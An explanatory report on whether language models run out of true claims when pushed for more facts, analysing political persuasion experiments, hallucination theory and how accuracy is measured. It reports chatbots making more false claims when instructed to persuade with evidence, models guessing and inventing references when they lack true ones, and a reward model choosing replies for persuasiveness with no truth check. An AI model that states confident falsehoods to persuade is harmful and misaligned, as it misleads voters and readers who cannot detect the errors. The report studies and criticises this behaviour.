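# Whether language models run out of true claims when pushed to give more facts

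## The finding and the question it raises

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, such as the replies of a chatbot like ChatGPT. In many experiments, a chatbot argues for a policy and volunteers report their opinions before and after the conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of these experiments that compared 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Models tended to persuade people more when they made more factual claims, but a smaller share of those claims was then accurate. For instance, 62% of the claims made by one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to argue from facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

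The gain in persuasion has since turned out to depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found no overall advantage in telling models to use information rather than simply to persuade, although Claude Sonnet 4 was more persuasive when told to use information. The question here is why accuracy fell, since it is not obvious that asking a model for more facts should lower the share of its claims that are accurate.

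David Rand, a co-author of the 2025 experiments, suggested a reason in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. If you need enough facts, he said, "you eventually are going to run out of good ones", and you fill the quota with worse ones. This report calls that hypothesis facts exhaustion: a model uses its most reliable claims first, then turns to less reliable ones. It may well be right, but the 2025 accuracy figures are averages over whole conversations. They don't show where in a conversation the false claims fell, and other explanations fit them too.

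### Where a model's factual statements come from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm uses an enormous collection of text to adjust the model's internal numbers until the model assigns high probability to similar text. The model picks up facts through these adjustments, whereas people enter facts into a database one by one. If the collection names Paris as the capital of France many thousands of times, the model learns to give "Paris" nearly all the probability after the words "the capital of France is", and the sentence it generates is true.

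The same process teaches the model grammar, spelling and the tone of a reference book far more reliably than it teaches most facts. Every sentence in the collection is evidence about grammar, but perhaps only one gives a particular person's birthday. The model can therefore write a well-formed, confident sentence with the wrong date in it, and a reader can't detect the error from the wording. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

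Errors of this kind would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show this by way of an easier task, which is to sort given statements into valid and invalid ones. Anyone with a language model can use its probabilities as a sorter, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high probability and rejecting the rest. If the sorter makes mistakes, the model must also generate mistakes, and at a higher rate:

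$$\text{rate of generated errors} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of sorting errors}$$

The bound is approximate. It assumes that wrong answers far outnumber right ones (364 wrong birthdays for each right one) and that the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies, as they tend to after pretraining.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. The theory predicts that a pretrained model should get wrong at least about as large a share of these facts as the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's. When a sample contains many things seen only once, it probably missed many more altogether. But models seldom make mistakes about facts that come up constantly, such as Einstein's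 birthday.

On any topic, then, a model has some well-supported claims that it can state with a high chance of being right, and others that are less reliable to varying degrees. This supports only part of facts exhaustion, which also requires the model to give its most reliable claims first. The theory concerns how reliable different facts are and does not imply that order.

Post-training, the second stage of development, turns the raw text generator into a usable assistant. It should encourage a model that has run out of true claims to stop or say that it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed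 ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests are, in effect, rewarding guesses.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and reward models

The 2025 experiments used several methods to make models more persuasive, and the methods act on different parts of the system.

A prompt is text that the model receives as input. It may contain the user's question, as well as instructions from whoever runs the chatbot that the user never sees. Prompting does not change the model itself. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight prompts for persuasion, including one that called for stories, one that called for appeals to moral values and one that simply instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt cast the model as a canvasser who relies on evidence. It instructed the model to lead with data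 and research findings, cite specific studies and experts, and "focus on NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of".

That last instruction asks for many facts, and for ones that a member of the public is unlikely to have come across. Such facts may well be rare in a model's training data too. A model could therefore follow the instruction by choosing obscure claims from its first sentence on, even with plenty of well-supported ones still unused.

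In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the replies they want and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it is more likely to produce similar ones. In the persuasion experiments, the examples were about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. A model trained on them may pick up whatever they had in common, including features that didn't help make them persuasive.

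A reward model is a second model, which predicts how well a reply will score on some goal. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted score. (Elsewhere developers often use a reward model to retrain the chatbot itself. Here it only picked among replies that the chatbot had already written.)

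This set-up scored candidate replies on persuasiveness, and no step checked whether they were true. If replies with more claims persuade better, the reward model will tend to pick them whether or not they are accurate. The risk extends beyond persuasion. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) points to earlier work on reward models as imperfect proxies for truth, where optimising for a high score can favour replies that merely sound plausible.

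### Counting claims and errors

A claim is a single statement whose truth someone can check. Papers on long-form factuality (the accuracy of answers of a paragraph or more) call this an atomic fact. "The policy cost £2 billion in 2023" is a claim in this sense, but "the policy is fair" is not.

To count claims at scale, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract them from each chatbot message. A version of the same model with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. The researchers told GPT-4o not to extract statements that are very obvious or extremely common knowledge, so the claim counts and accuracy figures exclude the statements a chatbot is least likely to get wrong.

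Three measures of error come up again and again in what follows. The error count is the total number of inaccurate claims in a response or conversation. The error rate is the share of claims that are inaccurate. Many papers report its complement, factual precision, which is the share of claims that evidence supports, so a precision of 90% is an error rate of 10%. The marginal error rate is the share of inaccurate claims among the extra claims that a model makes when someone pushes it to say more:

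$$\text{marginal error rate} = \frac{\text{errors in longer version} - \text{errors in shorter version}}{\text{claims in longer version} - \text{claims in shorter version}}$$

Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims about a housing policy, and one is false. Someone then pushes it for more evidence, and it makes thirty.

| Conversation | Error count | Error rate | Marginal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
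| 10 claims, 1 false | 1 | 10% | (starting point) |
| 30 claims, 3 false | 3 | 10% | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| 30 claims, 7 false | 7 | 23% | 6 of 20, or 30% |

If three of the thirty claims are false, the reader meets more errors than before, but the chatbot is just as reliable per claim. If seven are false, the error rate has more than doubled, and it is even higher among the twenty added claims, six of which are false. The overall rate is lower because it includes the first ten claims, nine of which are true. A moderate drop in overall accuracy can therefore accompany a steep drop in the accuracy of the claims a model adds.

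The marginal error rate treats the longer conversation as the shorter one plus twenty more claims, but in an experiment the longer conversation is usually a separate one, with a different person and perhaps different claims from the start. Suppose the chatbot discarded its original ten claims and wrote thirty new ones, each with the same 23% chance of being false. The calculation would still give an error rate of about 30% for the "extra" twenty. Facts exhaustion would also produce a high marginal error rate, so the rate alone does not show that a model ran out of true claims.

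To compare models, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation and then averaged those shares, leaving out conversations with no claims. A conversation with two claims therefore counts as much as one with forty, so multiplying an average error rate by an average number of claims gives only a rough count of errors.

The remaining measure is information density, which in this literature means the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in one conversation. The name is misleading because the number is not divided by words or minutes, so a chatbot can score higher by talking for longer.

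Counting claims per word instead of per conversation can reverse the ranking of which AI is denser in claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let some AI persuaders write freely, at about 294 words a reply, and held others to the length and speed of a human typist, at about 55 words. The conversations had nearly the same number of turns. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12, so the unrestricted AI was about three times as dense by the usual measure. But these averages work out to roughly 2 claims per hundred words for the unrestricted AI and more than 3 for the restricted one.

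The number of messages matters in the same way. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the 2025 information prompt to a newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, and counted 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the average in the 2025 experiments. Per conversation the gap is much narrower, at about 8.5 claims against 5.6, because their conversations were shorter: about four chatbot messages each, where the earlier ones had about seven. (The 2025 averages also include prompts that did not ask for facts, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the newer model.)

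### Why the answer matters

If pushing a model for more facts raises the number of errors but not the error rate, someone who reads thirty claims will meet more false ones than someone who reads ten, but the same caution suits every claim. If the error rate also rises, the later items in a long list of evidence deserve less trust, on average, than the earlier ones, which is close to the opposite of how people usually treat such a list.

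Readers seem poorly placed to make that adjustment themselves. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Anyone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore has a reason to have it make more claims, and little pressure from audiences to keep them true.

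Which remedies could work also depends on why accuracy falls. If a model runs short of well-supported claims, limiting how many it makes should raise accuracy again, and so should giving it a search tool to find more of them. But if the prompt or the training changes the sort of claim a model makes from the first sentence onward, a limit would only make replies shorter, with the same share of errors.

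## What a limited stock of true claims predicts

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) named the facts exhaustion hypothesis. The hypothesis can hold even if reliability declines gradually from one claim to the next, without a sharp boundary between what a model knows and what it makes up. Simple arithmetic turns it into predictions that an experiment could contradict.

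### A worked example

Imagine a list of every claim a model could make on some topic, running from the most likely to be true to the least likely. If $p_1$ is the chance that the first claim is true, $p_2$ the chance that the second is, and so on, then

$$p_1 \geq p_2 \geq p_3 \geq \dots$$

If the model works down the list, its expected accuracy after $n$ claims is the average of the first $n$ chances:

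$$A_n = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

One more claim changes that average by

$$A_{n+1} - A_n = \frac{p_{n+1} - A_n}{n+1}$$

Accuracy falls whenever the next claim's chance of being true is below the average so far, even if that claim is probably true. For example, if a chatbot's claims have averaged 95%, adding one with a 90% chance of being true lowers the average. Accuracy can't rise again later in the list, because no later claim is more likely to be true than the ones before it.

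The expected number of errors is $n(1 - A_n)$. As $A_n$ falls, this number grows faster than the number of claims. Suppose ten claims have a 0.95 chance of being true, ten have a 0.80 chance and ten have a 0.55 chance:

| Claims made | Expected true claims | Expected errors | Accuracy | Error rate among the latest ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 87.5% | 20% |
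| 30 | 23 | 7 | 76.7% | 45% |

Going from ten claims to thirty multiplies the number of errors by fourteen. The last ten claims still include five or six true ones, so the model has not run out of true claims, only of claims that it can state with a high chance of being right. Whether it should continue depends on how the claims will be used. A researcher who will check each one might want all thirty, but a voter who will check none is better off with ten.

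The fall begins only when the request outgrows the stock. If the topic offered a hundred claims at 0.95, the model could make thirty of them and stay at 95%. So short lists may show very little. *ListQA*, a 2026 test of factual questions whose answers are lists, fits that expectation. In *ListQA* (2026), models typically scored one to three points lower when the correct answer had four to eight items than when it had three, and scores were roughly level from four items to eight. (Questions with longer answers are also different questions, so even the small gap may have some other cause.)

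### Surest claims first

The example assumes that the model states its surest claims first, and this assumption does most of the work. Here is the same stock of thirty claims in three different orders:

| Claims made | Surest first | Random order | Least sure first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 76.7% | 55% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| 30 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

If a model gives its claims in random order, expected accuracy is 76.7% throughout. Errors grow only in proportion to the number of claims, so a limited stock of reliable claims doesn't by itself make accuracy fall. A real model's order is probably somewhere between perfect and random. If its first ten claims included six of the strongest, three from the middle and one of the weakest, accuracy would start at 86.5% and fall by about 10 points by the thirtieth claim, compared with 18 points in perfect order.

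A model might put its surest claims first because it has some internal signal of which claims are sound. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) describes a filter that splits GPT-4's answers into claims, scores each claim by how often it appears when GPT-4 answers the same question repeatedly, and deletes those with low scores. This improved correctness by 20–50% while keeping most of the claims, so GPT-4's output contains information about which claims are more likely to be true. But the filter did the sorting, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 itself puts the better claims first.

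Scores of this kind don't always sort well. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions using documents that a search system had found for it. When the researchers tightened the filter so that it kept 11% of the claims instead of 67%, the surviving claims were no more accurate: the supported share went from 90.3% to 86.7%. Yet the share of answers with no unsupported claim at all rose from 76.6% to 88.5%. One likely reason is that an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error. (The strict filter also left fewer questions with any answer, so the two sets of answers aren't quite comparable.)

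The order might also come from imitation. Encyclopedia entries tend to open with a person's birth, nationality and profession, which many other sources repeat, and give obscure details later. A model that had learned to write in that order would put well-supported claims first even if it had no signal of its own reliability. Imitation is less likely to produce this order in a political argument, where a writer might save a striking statistic for the end.

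A model could choose its surest claims without stating them in order. Suppose a chatbot's instructions call for thirty facts. It might start with its strongest claims and work down to its weakest, or it might choose all thirty at the outset and scatter the weak ones throughout. Either way, its thirty claims are less accurate on average than the ten it would have made otherwise, but errors become more frequent towards the end only if it states the strongest claims first. The information prompt in the 2025 persuasion experiments came before the first message, so a shortage of good claims could have lowered accuracy from the beginning of the conversation.

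### Guessing instead of stopping

Accuracy falls only if the model also keeps making claims when its true ones run low. If it stopped or expressed uncertainty instead, its accuracy would hold up.

Kalai and colleagues propose a way of grading models that makes the choice explicit. The instructions name a level of confidence $t$, and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A claim with chance $p$ of being true then has an expected score of

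$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.9$ a mistake costs nine points, and a model with the thirty claims above should stop after ten of them, at 95% accuracy. At $t = 0.75$ it should stop after twenty, at 87.5%. At $t = 0.5$ it should make all thirty. Ordinary grading, which doesn't penalise wrong answers, amounts to $t = 0$, so any guess is worth making.

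On this account, a model that runs out of true claims produces falsehoods only because something in its training or instructions favours guessing. This fits Kalai and colleagues' view that hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) are not inevitable, since a model can abstain.

*HALoGEN* (2025) includes a test in which the stock of true answers is known exactly and is smaller than the number requested. Its prompts ask for items from a familiar list that meet a spelling condition. For example, a prompt might ask for five days of the week that start with S. After Saturday and Sunday, the model must either point out the problem or invent something.

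Requests for academic references come close to that situation, and models seldom stop. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The models supplied 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested, and only one model refused a topic. When the smallest models had nothing to recall, they filled the list anyway. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication.

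The prompt may have encouraged this, because its instructions were to provide only the list, with no commentary. A model that followed them exactly had no way to indicate that it could name only four suitable papers. The information prompt was less rigid, but it also called for evidence and gave no credit for leaving something out.

A model that stops to avoid making unsupported claims may leave questions unanswered, which is a particular problem for a chatbot whose job is to persuade. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) applied filters to answers from Llama 3.1 8B and the much newer GPT-6 Luna. With stricter reliability targets, more of the filtered answers were free of unsupported claims, but fewer questions got any answer at all.

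A model can also avoid errors by being vaguer, saying that a policy began "in the early 2000s" instead of inventing a year. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) develops a system that adjusts how specific each claim in an answer is. It cites earlier work in which making claims vaguer could work better than deleting them. A prompt that demands data and named studies pushes the model to be more specific.

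### Arguing one side

A chatbot has fewer true claims to use when it is trying to persuade, because not everything it knows about the topic supports its argument. David Rand, a co-author of the 2025 experiments, told Scientific American that problems start when a bot runs out of accurate evidence for its argument.

Suppose half the claims at each level of reliability in the example support the chatbot's side. It then has five claims at 0.95, five at 0.80 and five at 0.55. Its accuracy falls to 87.5% after ten claims, while a neutral chatbot's would take twenty claims to fall that far. After fifteen claims, it has no usable claims left.

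One side of an issue may have more good evidence than the other. If only two of the ten strongest claims support the chatbot's side, and half of the remaining claims do, its accuracy after ten claims is 75.5%, slightly lower than a neutral chatbot's after thirty. Facts exhaustion therefore predicts that the same model, on the same issue, will make more false claims, and make them sooner, when it argues the side with less good evidence.

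In practice the restriction is looser. A persuasive chatbot can include background facts that favour neither side, such as when a law took effect or how many people it covers. These will often be among the claims it is least likely to get wrong, though the instruction in the information prompt to give little-known facts would rule some of them out.

### Why rare facts are error-prone

The declining chances in the example are assumptions, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a reason to expect a similar decline, because its theory predicts more errors on facts that are rare in the training text. The theory doesn't cover the order in which a model states its claims, so it doesn't predict that longer answers are less accurate per claim.

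For open-ended requests such as "write a biography", Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. This count can't test for facts exhaustion, because longer responses are more likely to contain a falsehood even when each claim is equally likely to be true. Suppose every claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. A response of ten claims is then entirely true 35% of the time, and a response of thirty claims only 4% of the time, even though the model hasn't run out of true claims.

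Some related theory is closer to the idea of a limited stock. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. But these proofs concern everything a model could produce, and don't show when it would start making invalid statements in a conversation about, say, housing policy.

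*Predictable Confabulations* puts numbers on the link between rarity and error. Smith and colleagues scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, correct in its details and relevant. They then fitted a curve to the scores of 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, for every word):

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

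$P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic comes up in training text. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a quality of about 0.58 on climate change and about 0.15 on rural school dropout.

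The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.599$). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the topic adds another 18%. Individual models can fall far from the curve, but even the largest model in the study did worse on rarer topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Smith and colleagues describe highly cited papers as the ones that models recall first, by which they mean that small models recall only famous papers and larger ones recall obscure papers as well. They aren't describing the order of the ten references in a list, so the result isn't direct evidence that a model uses well-known facts first.

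The experiment also did not vary the number of references requested. A direct test would be to ask the same model for five, then ten, then forty references on the same topic. Still, asking for ten references on increasingly rare topics is somewhat like asking for more and more references on one topic, because in both cases the request grows relative to the material the model can draw on.

This comparison is hard to interpret because rarity can lower accuracy in two ways. A rare topic may have fewer well-known papers, so a list of ten soon uses them up. Or each paper on it, including the best-known, may be harder for the model to recall. The model runs out of true claims only in the first case. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their count of scholarly works reflects both the number of facts on a topic and how strongly the training text reinforces each one. Checking accuracy by position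 in the list would help separate the two. If the model knows only a few papers on a rare topic but recalls them well, its first reference should be nearly as accurate as its first on a common topic.

### Rival explanations

At least five things other than facts exhaustion could explain GPT-4o's drop in accuracy under the information prompt. The table compares their predictions with those of facts exhaustion and of a constant error rate, which assumes that accuracy doesn't fall. "Early" and "late" refer to the position of claims in a long, fact-heavy reply, which is compared with a short, ordinary one.

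| Explanation | Early claims | Late claims | A result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts exhaustion | As accurate | Less accurate | A fresh topic restores accuracy |
| Constant error rate | As accurate | As accurate | Errors grow only in proportion to claims |
| Lower standard for every claim | Less accurate | No worse than the early ones | Accuracy falls even when the number of claims stays the same |
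| Riskier kinds of claim | Less accurate, if the shift comes at once | Depends on the mix | The fall disappears when statistics are compared only with statistics |
| Errors that breed errors | As accurate | Less accurate after a mistake | A false claim planted early lowers later accuracy |
| Long context | As accurate | Less accurate | A fresh topic does not help |
| Stricter measurement | Seem as accurate | Seem less accurate | Better fact-checking removes the fall |

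The prediction in the row for facts exhaustion depends on the model stating its surest claims first. If it instead picks all its claims at the outset and scatters the weak ones throughout, the early claims will be less accurate too, and facts exhaustion will be hard to distinguish from the model applying a lower standard.

Accuracy could also fall because a prompt that insists on evidence lowers the model's threshold for making a claim, perhaps from 90% confidence to 50%. In the example, the ordinary prompt would allow only the ten claims at 0.95, while the insistent prompt would allow all thirty. If the model chose among the thirty at random, its expected accuracy would be 76.7%, even if it made only ten claims. So the same stock can produce the same fall without the model running out of true claims. Limiting the number of claims is the obvious way to tell the two explanations apart.

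**Riskier kinds of claim.** "Rents rose after the reform" is easier to get right than "rents rose by 7.4% in the two years after the reform". A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while a guess at the season has about a 1-in-4 chance. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs in exams are often specific, such as an exact date where "sometime in autumn" would be safer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrote answers to difficult factual questions to be less specific, and the vaguer they became, the more often they were correct.

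A prompt that asks for data and specific studies could therefore lower accuracy by changing the type of claim the model makes, even if it knows the topic equally well. This explanation can overlap with facts exhaustion. If a chatbot makes its general points early and gives exact figures only once it has nothing else to add, exhaustion causes the shift to riskier claims.

A language model generates each word based on all the text before it, including its own mistakes. If it gives the wrong starting date for a scheme, it may then describe events that fit that date. Zhao and colleagues call this error propagation. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was also unsupported. The ratios were higher in larger models.

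Facts exhaustion can produce such a ratio on its own. Suppose that no error in the thirty-claim example influences any other. A claim is still false about 35% of the time when it follows a false claim and about 21% of the time when it follows a true one. The ratio is 1.7 because the weak claims are grouped at the end of the list. Showing that one error causes the next requires an intervention, such as planting a false statement and observing what follows.

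**Long context.** A model may become less accurate as the text before its next word gets longer, whatever that text is about. If so, changing the subject should make no difference, whereas facts exhaustion predicts that accuracy will recover when the model moves to a topic on which it still has strong claims left to make. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that accuracy fell from one requested fact to the next even though the prompt fixed their order. The models could not put their strongest claims first, so something other than facts exhaustion probably contributed to the decline.

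Obscure claims may be harder to check as well as harder to get right, which would make the measurement stricter for later claims. Suppose all thirty claims in the example had a 95% chance of being true, but the fact-checker could confirm all the true claims in the first ten, only 84% of those in the second ten, and only 58% of those in the last ten. Measured accuracy would be 95%, 80% and 55% for the three groups, almost the same as before.

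Fact-checkers seem to err in this direction. Smith and colleagues compared their automatic reference checker with human raters on 301 ratings. Smith co-founded the checking service, so the other four authors ran the comparison. The checker never passed a fake reference as real. All 17 disagreements involved real papers that it could not confirm, and each reference had a defect such as a wrong year. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by language models, also warns that a verdict of insufficient evidence does not mean a claim is false.

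*Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted models' claims into three groups labelled E, N and C, which in this kind of work normally stand for entailed by the evidence, neutral and contradicted. When the target range rose from 5–10 claims to 100–200, DeepSeek V3.2's entailed share fell from 56% to 32%, but its contradicted share also fell, from 11% to 7%, and its neutral share grew from 33% to 61%. GPT-5.4 showed no such drop in its entailed share, which was 54% at 33–66 claims and 55% at 100–200. Counting only contradicted claims as errors would suggest that DeepSeek became slightly more accurate as it supplied more claims, while counting all unconfirmed claims as errors would suggest that it became much less accurate. The neutral claims could be true but hard to look up, or they could be inventions about matters so obscure that no source contradicts them.

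## Persuasion experiments that raised the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive, but they also measured accuracy. They randomly assigned prompts, models and training methods, so their results show which of these lowered accuracy. They never varied the number of claims on its own, which makes it harder to tell why accuracy fell.

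### How the experiments worked

In all three experiments, adults in the UK each read a political position, rated their support for it from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a model and rated their support again. One position was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Participants could take up to ten turns and could stop after two without losing their fee. They took seven on average, which lasted about nine minutes. A control group chatted about something harmless, such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

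The experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and covered 707 positions. They involved 42,357 different people, or 76,977 participants if each person is counted once for every experiment they joined. About 91,000 persuasive conversations produced 466,769 claims, and the automatic fact-checker rated 81% of the claims accurate.

The 19 models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. The researchers trained most of the open models for conversation in the same way. Among these, accuracy rose by about five points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in pretraining, as one would expect if larger models know more. But in the second experiment GPT-4.5 was 13 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released more than two years earlier. GPT-4.5 almost certainly knows more than GPT-3.5, so if it was less accurate because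 it ran short of well-supported claims, it must have used them up much faster.

Each persuasive chatbot received one of eight prompts. These are their results in the third experiment, which tested four closed models:

| Prompt | Approach | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts, data and named studies | 21.8 | +2.8 points |
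| Debate | Many kinds of argument, as a professional advocate might use | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Mega | Any mix of the other strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Norms | Evidence that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Storytelling | Stories about individuals | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | Listen first, argue later | 2.4 | −3.5 |
| Moral reframing | Appeals to the person's own values | 2.1 | −1.8 |

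Prompts that produced more claims were usually more persuasive. Across all the experiments, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The norms prompt, however, produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt and persuaded people slightly less.

In the third experiment, OpenAI's models made more claims per message under the information prompt. They sent about 6.5 messages per conversation, compared with 6.9 under the other prompts, so longer conversations don't explain the extra claims. The prompt included an instruction to keep to the same approach throughout the conversation, so a model that followed it had to find new evidence for every reply.

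### How far accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by comparing the information prompt with the other seven combined. But some of those seven also asked for evidence. The mega prompt included the information prompt's main instructions as one of its options, and the norms prompt called for statistics where possible. A comparison with prompts that never mention evidence might therefore have found a larger fall in accuracy.

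The main article reports only that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. The supplement gives the averages, 27.8 and 9.4. It also has figures for three other models in the third experiment and for two in the second. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the other seven prompts and the second is for the information prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the averages.

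| Model | Claims | Accurate | Errors per conversation | Marginal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Second experiment* | | | | |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.8 → 11.6 | 82% → 73% | 0.5 → 3.1 | 30% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.0 → 21.2 | 70% → 56% | 2.3 → 9.4 | 53% |
| *Third experiment* | | | | |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 0.3 → 1.7 | 17% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 1.5 → 6.2 | 34% |
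| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 2.0 → 10.5 | 46% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 3.5 → 19.4 | 72% |

Accuracy fell in every row, and the differences are too large to be chance. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the newer GPT-4o's accuracy under the information prompt runs from 60.7% to 63.6%.

Comparing figures within an experiment is safer than comparing them between experiments. GPT-4.5 made about eight claims under the other seven prompts in both experiments, but was 70% accurate in one and 82% in the other. The older GPT-4o also scored higher in the third experiment. Something other than the number of claims evidently changed these scores by around ten points. Because it affected both models, it may have had more to do with the measurement than with the models.

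### How many of the extra claims were false

The newer GPT-4o made about 2.0 false claims per conversation under the other prompts and 10.5 under the information prompt. That is 8.5 more errors among 18.4 more claims:

$$\text{marginal error rate} = \frac{10.5 - 2.0}{27.8 - 9.4} \approx 46\%$$

So if the model kept its original claims and added others, nearly half of the extra claims were false. This result doesn't depend much on the exact counts. Treating the article's bounds of 10 and 25 as averages gives 49%.

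Some of the extra errors would have occurred even if the model had stayed just as reliable, simply because it made more claims. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of claims under the other prompts and the information prompt, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates, then

$$\text{extra errors} = \underbrace{(n_2 - n_1)\,e_1}_{\text{more claims at the old rate}} + \underbrace{n_2\,(e_2 - e_1)}_{\text{higher error rate}}$$

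For the newer GPT-4o, making more claims accounts for about 4.0 extra errors and the higher error rate for about 4.5, so a constant error rate would have produced slightly less than half of the increase. For Grok-3, the figures are about 6 and 10. For the older GPT-4o in the third experiment, making more claims accounts for more of the increase (about 0.8 errors) than the higher rate does (about 0.6).

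(This division counts the higher error rate against all the claims in the longer conversation. Someone could instead count it against only the original 9.4, which would attribute 1.5 of the newer GPT-4o's extra errors to the higher rate and 7.0 to the number of claims. The version above is more useful here because its first term is the prediction of a constant error rate.)

The four models in the third experiment form a pattern that fits facts exhaustion. The more claims a model added, the more its accuracy fell:

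| Model | Claims added | Fall in accuracy | Fall per added claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7.9 | 5.1 points | 0.6 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 18.4 | 16.2 | 0.9 |
| Grok-3 | 22.2 | 28.4 | 1.3 |

The falls in accuracy grow faster than the number of claims added. The older GPT-4o increased its claims by a factor of 3.7, and the other models by a factor of about three or slightly less, yet the older GPT-4o lost the least accuracy. This makes sense if each model has a limited stock of true claims, because going from 3 claims to 11 might not exhaust it, while going from 13 to 35 might.

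Under the information prompt, multiplying the averages gives about 16 accurate claims per conversation for GPT-4.5, 17 for the newer GPT-4o and 16 for Grok-3. Grok-3 made 13 more claims than GPT-4.5 but about the same number of accurate ones. These models seem to have been approaching a limit on how many true claims they could make in one short political conversation.

But this comparison covers only four models, and they differ in much more than how many claims they make. Grok-3 was already the least accurate of the four under the other prompts. Perhaps the models that added the most claims also followed the request for little-known information most literally, and so made the most obscure claims. The similar totals could also be a coincidence.

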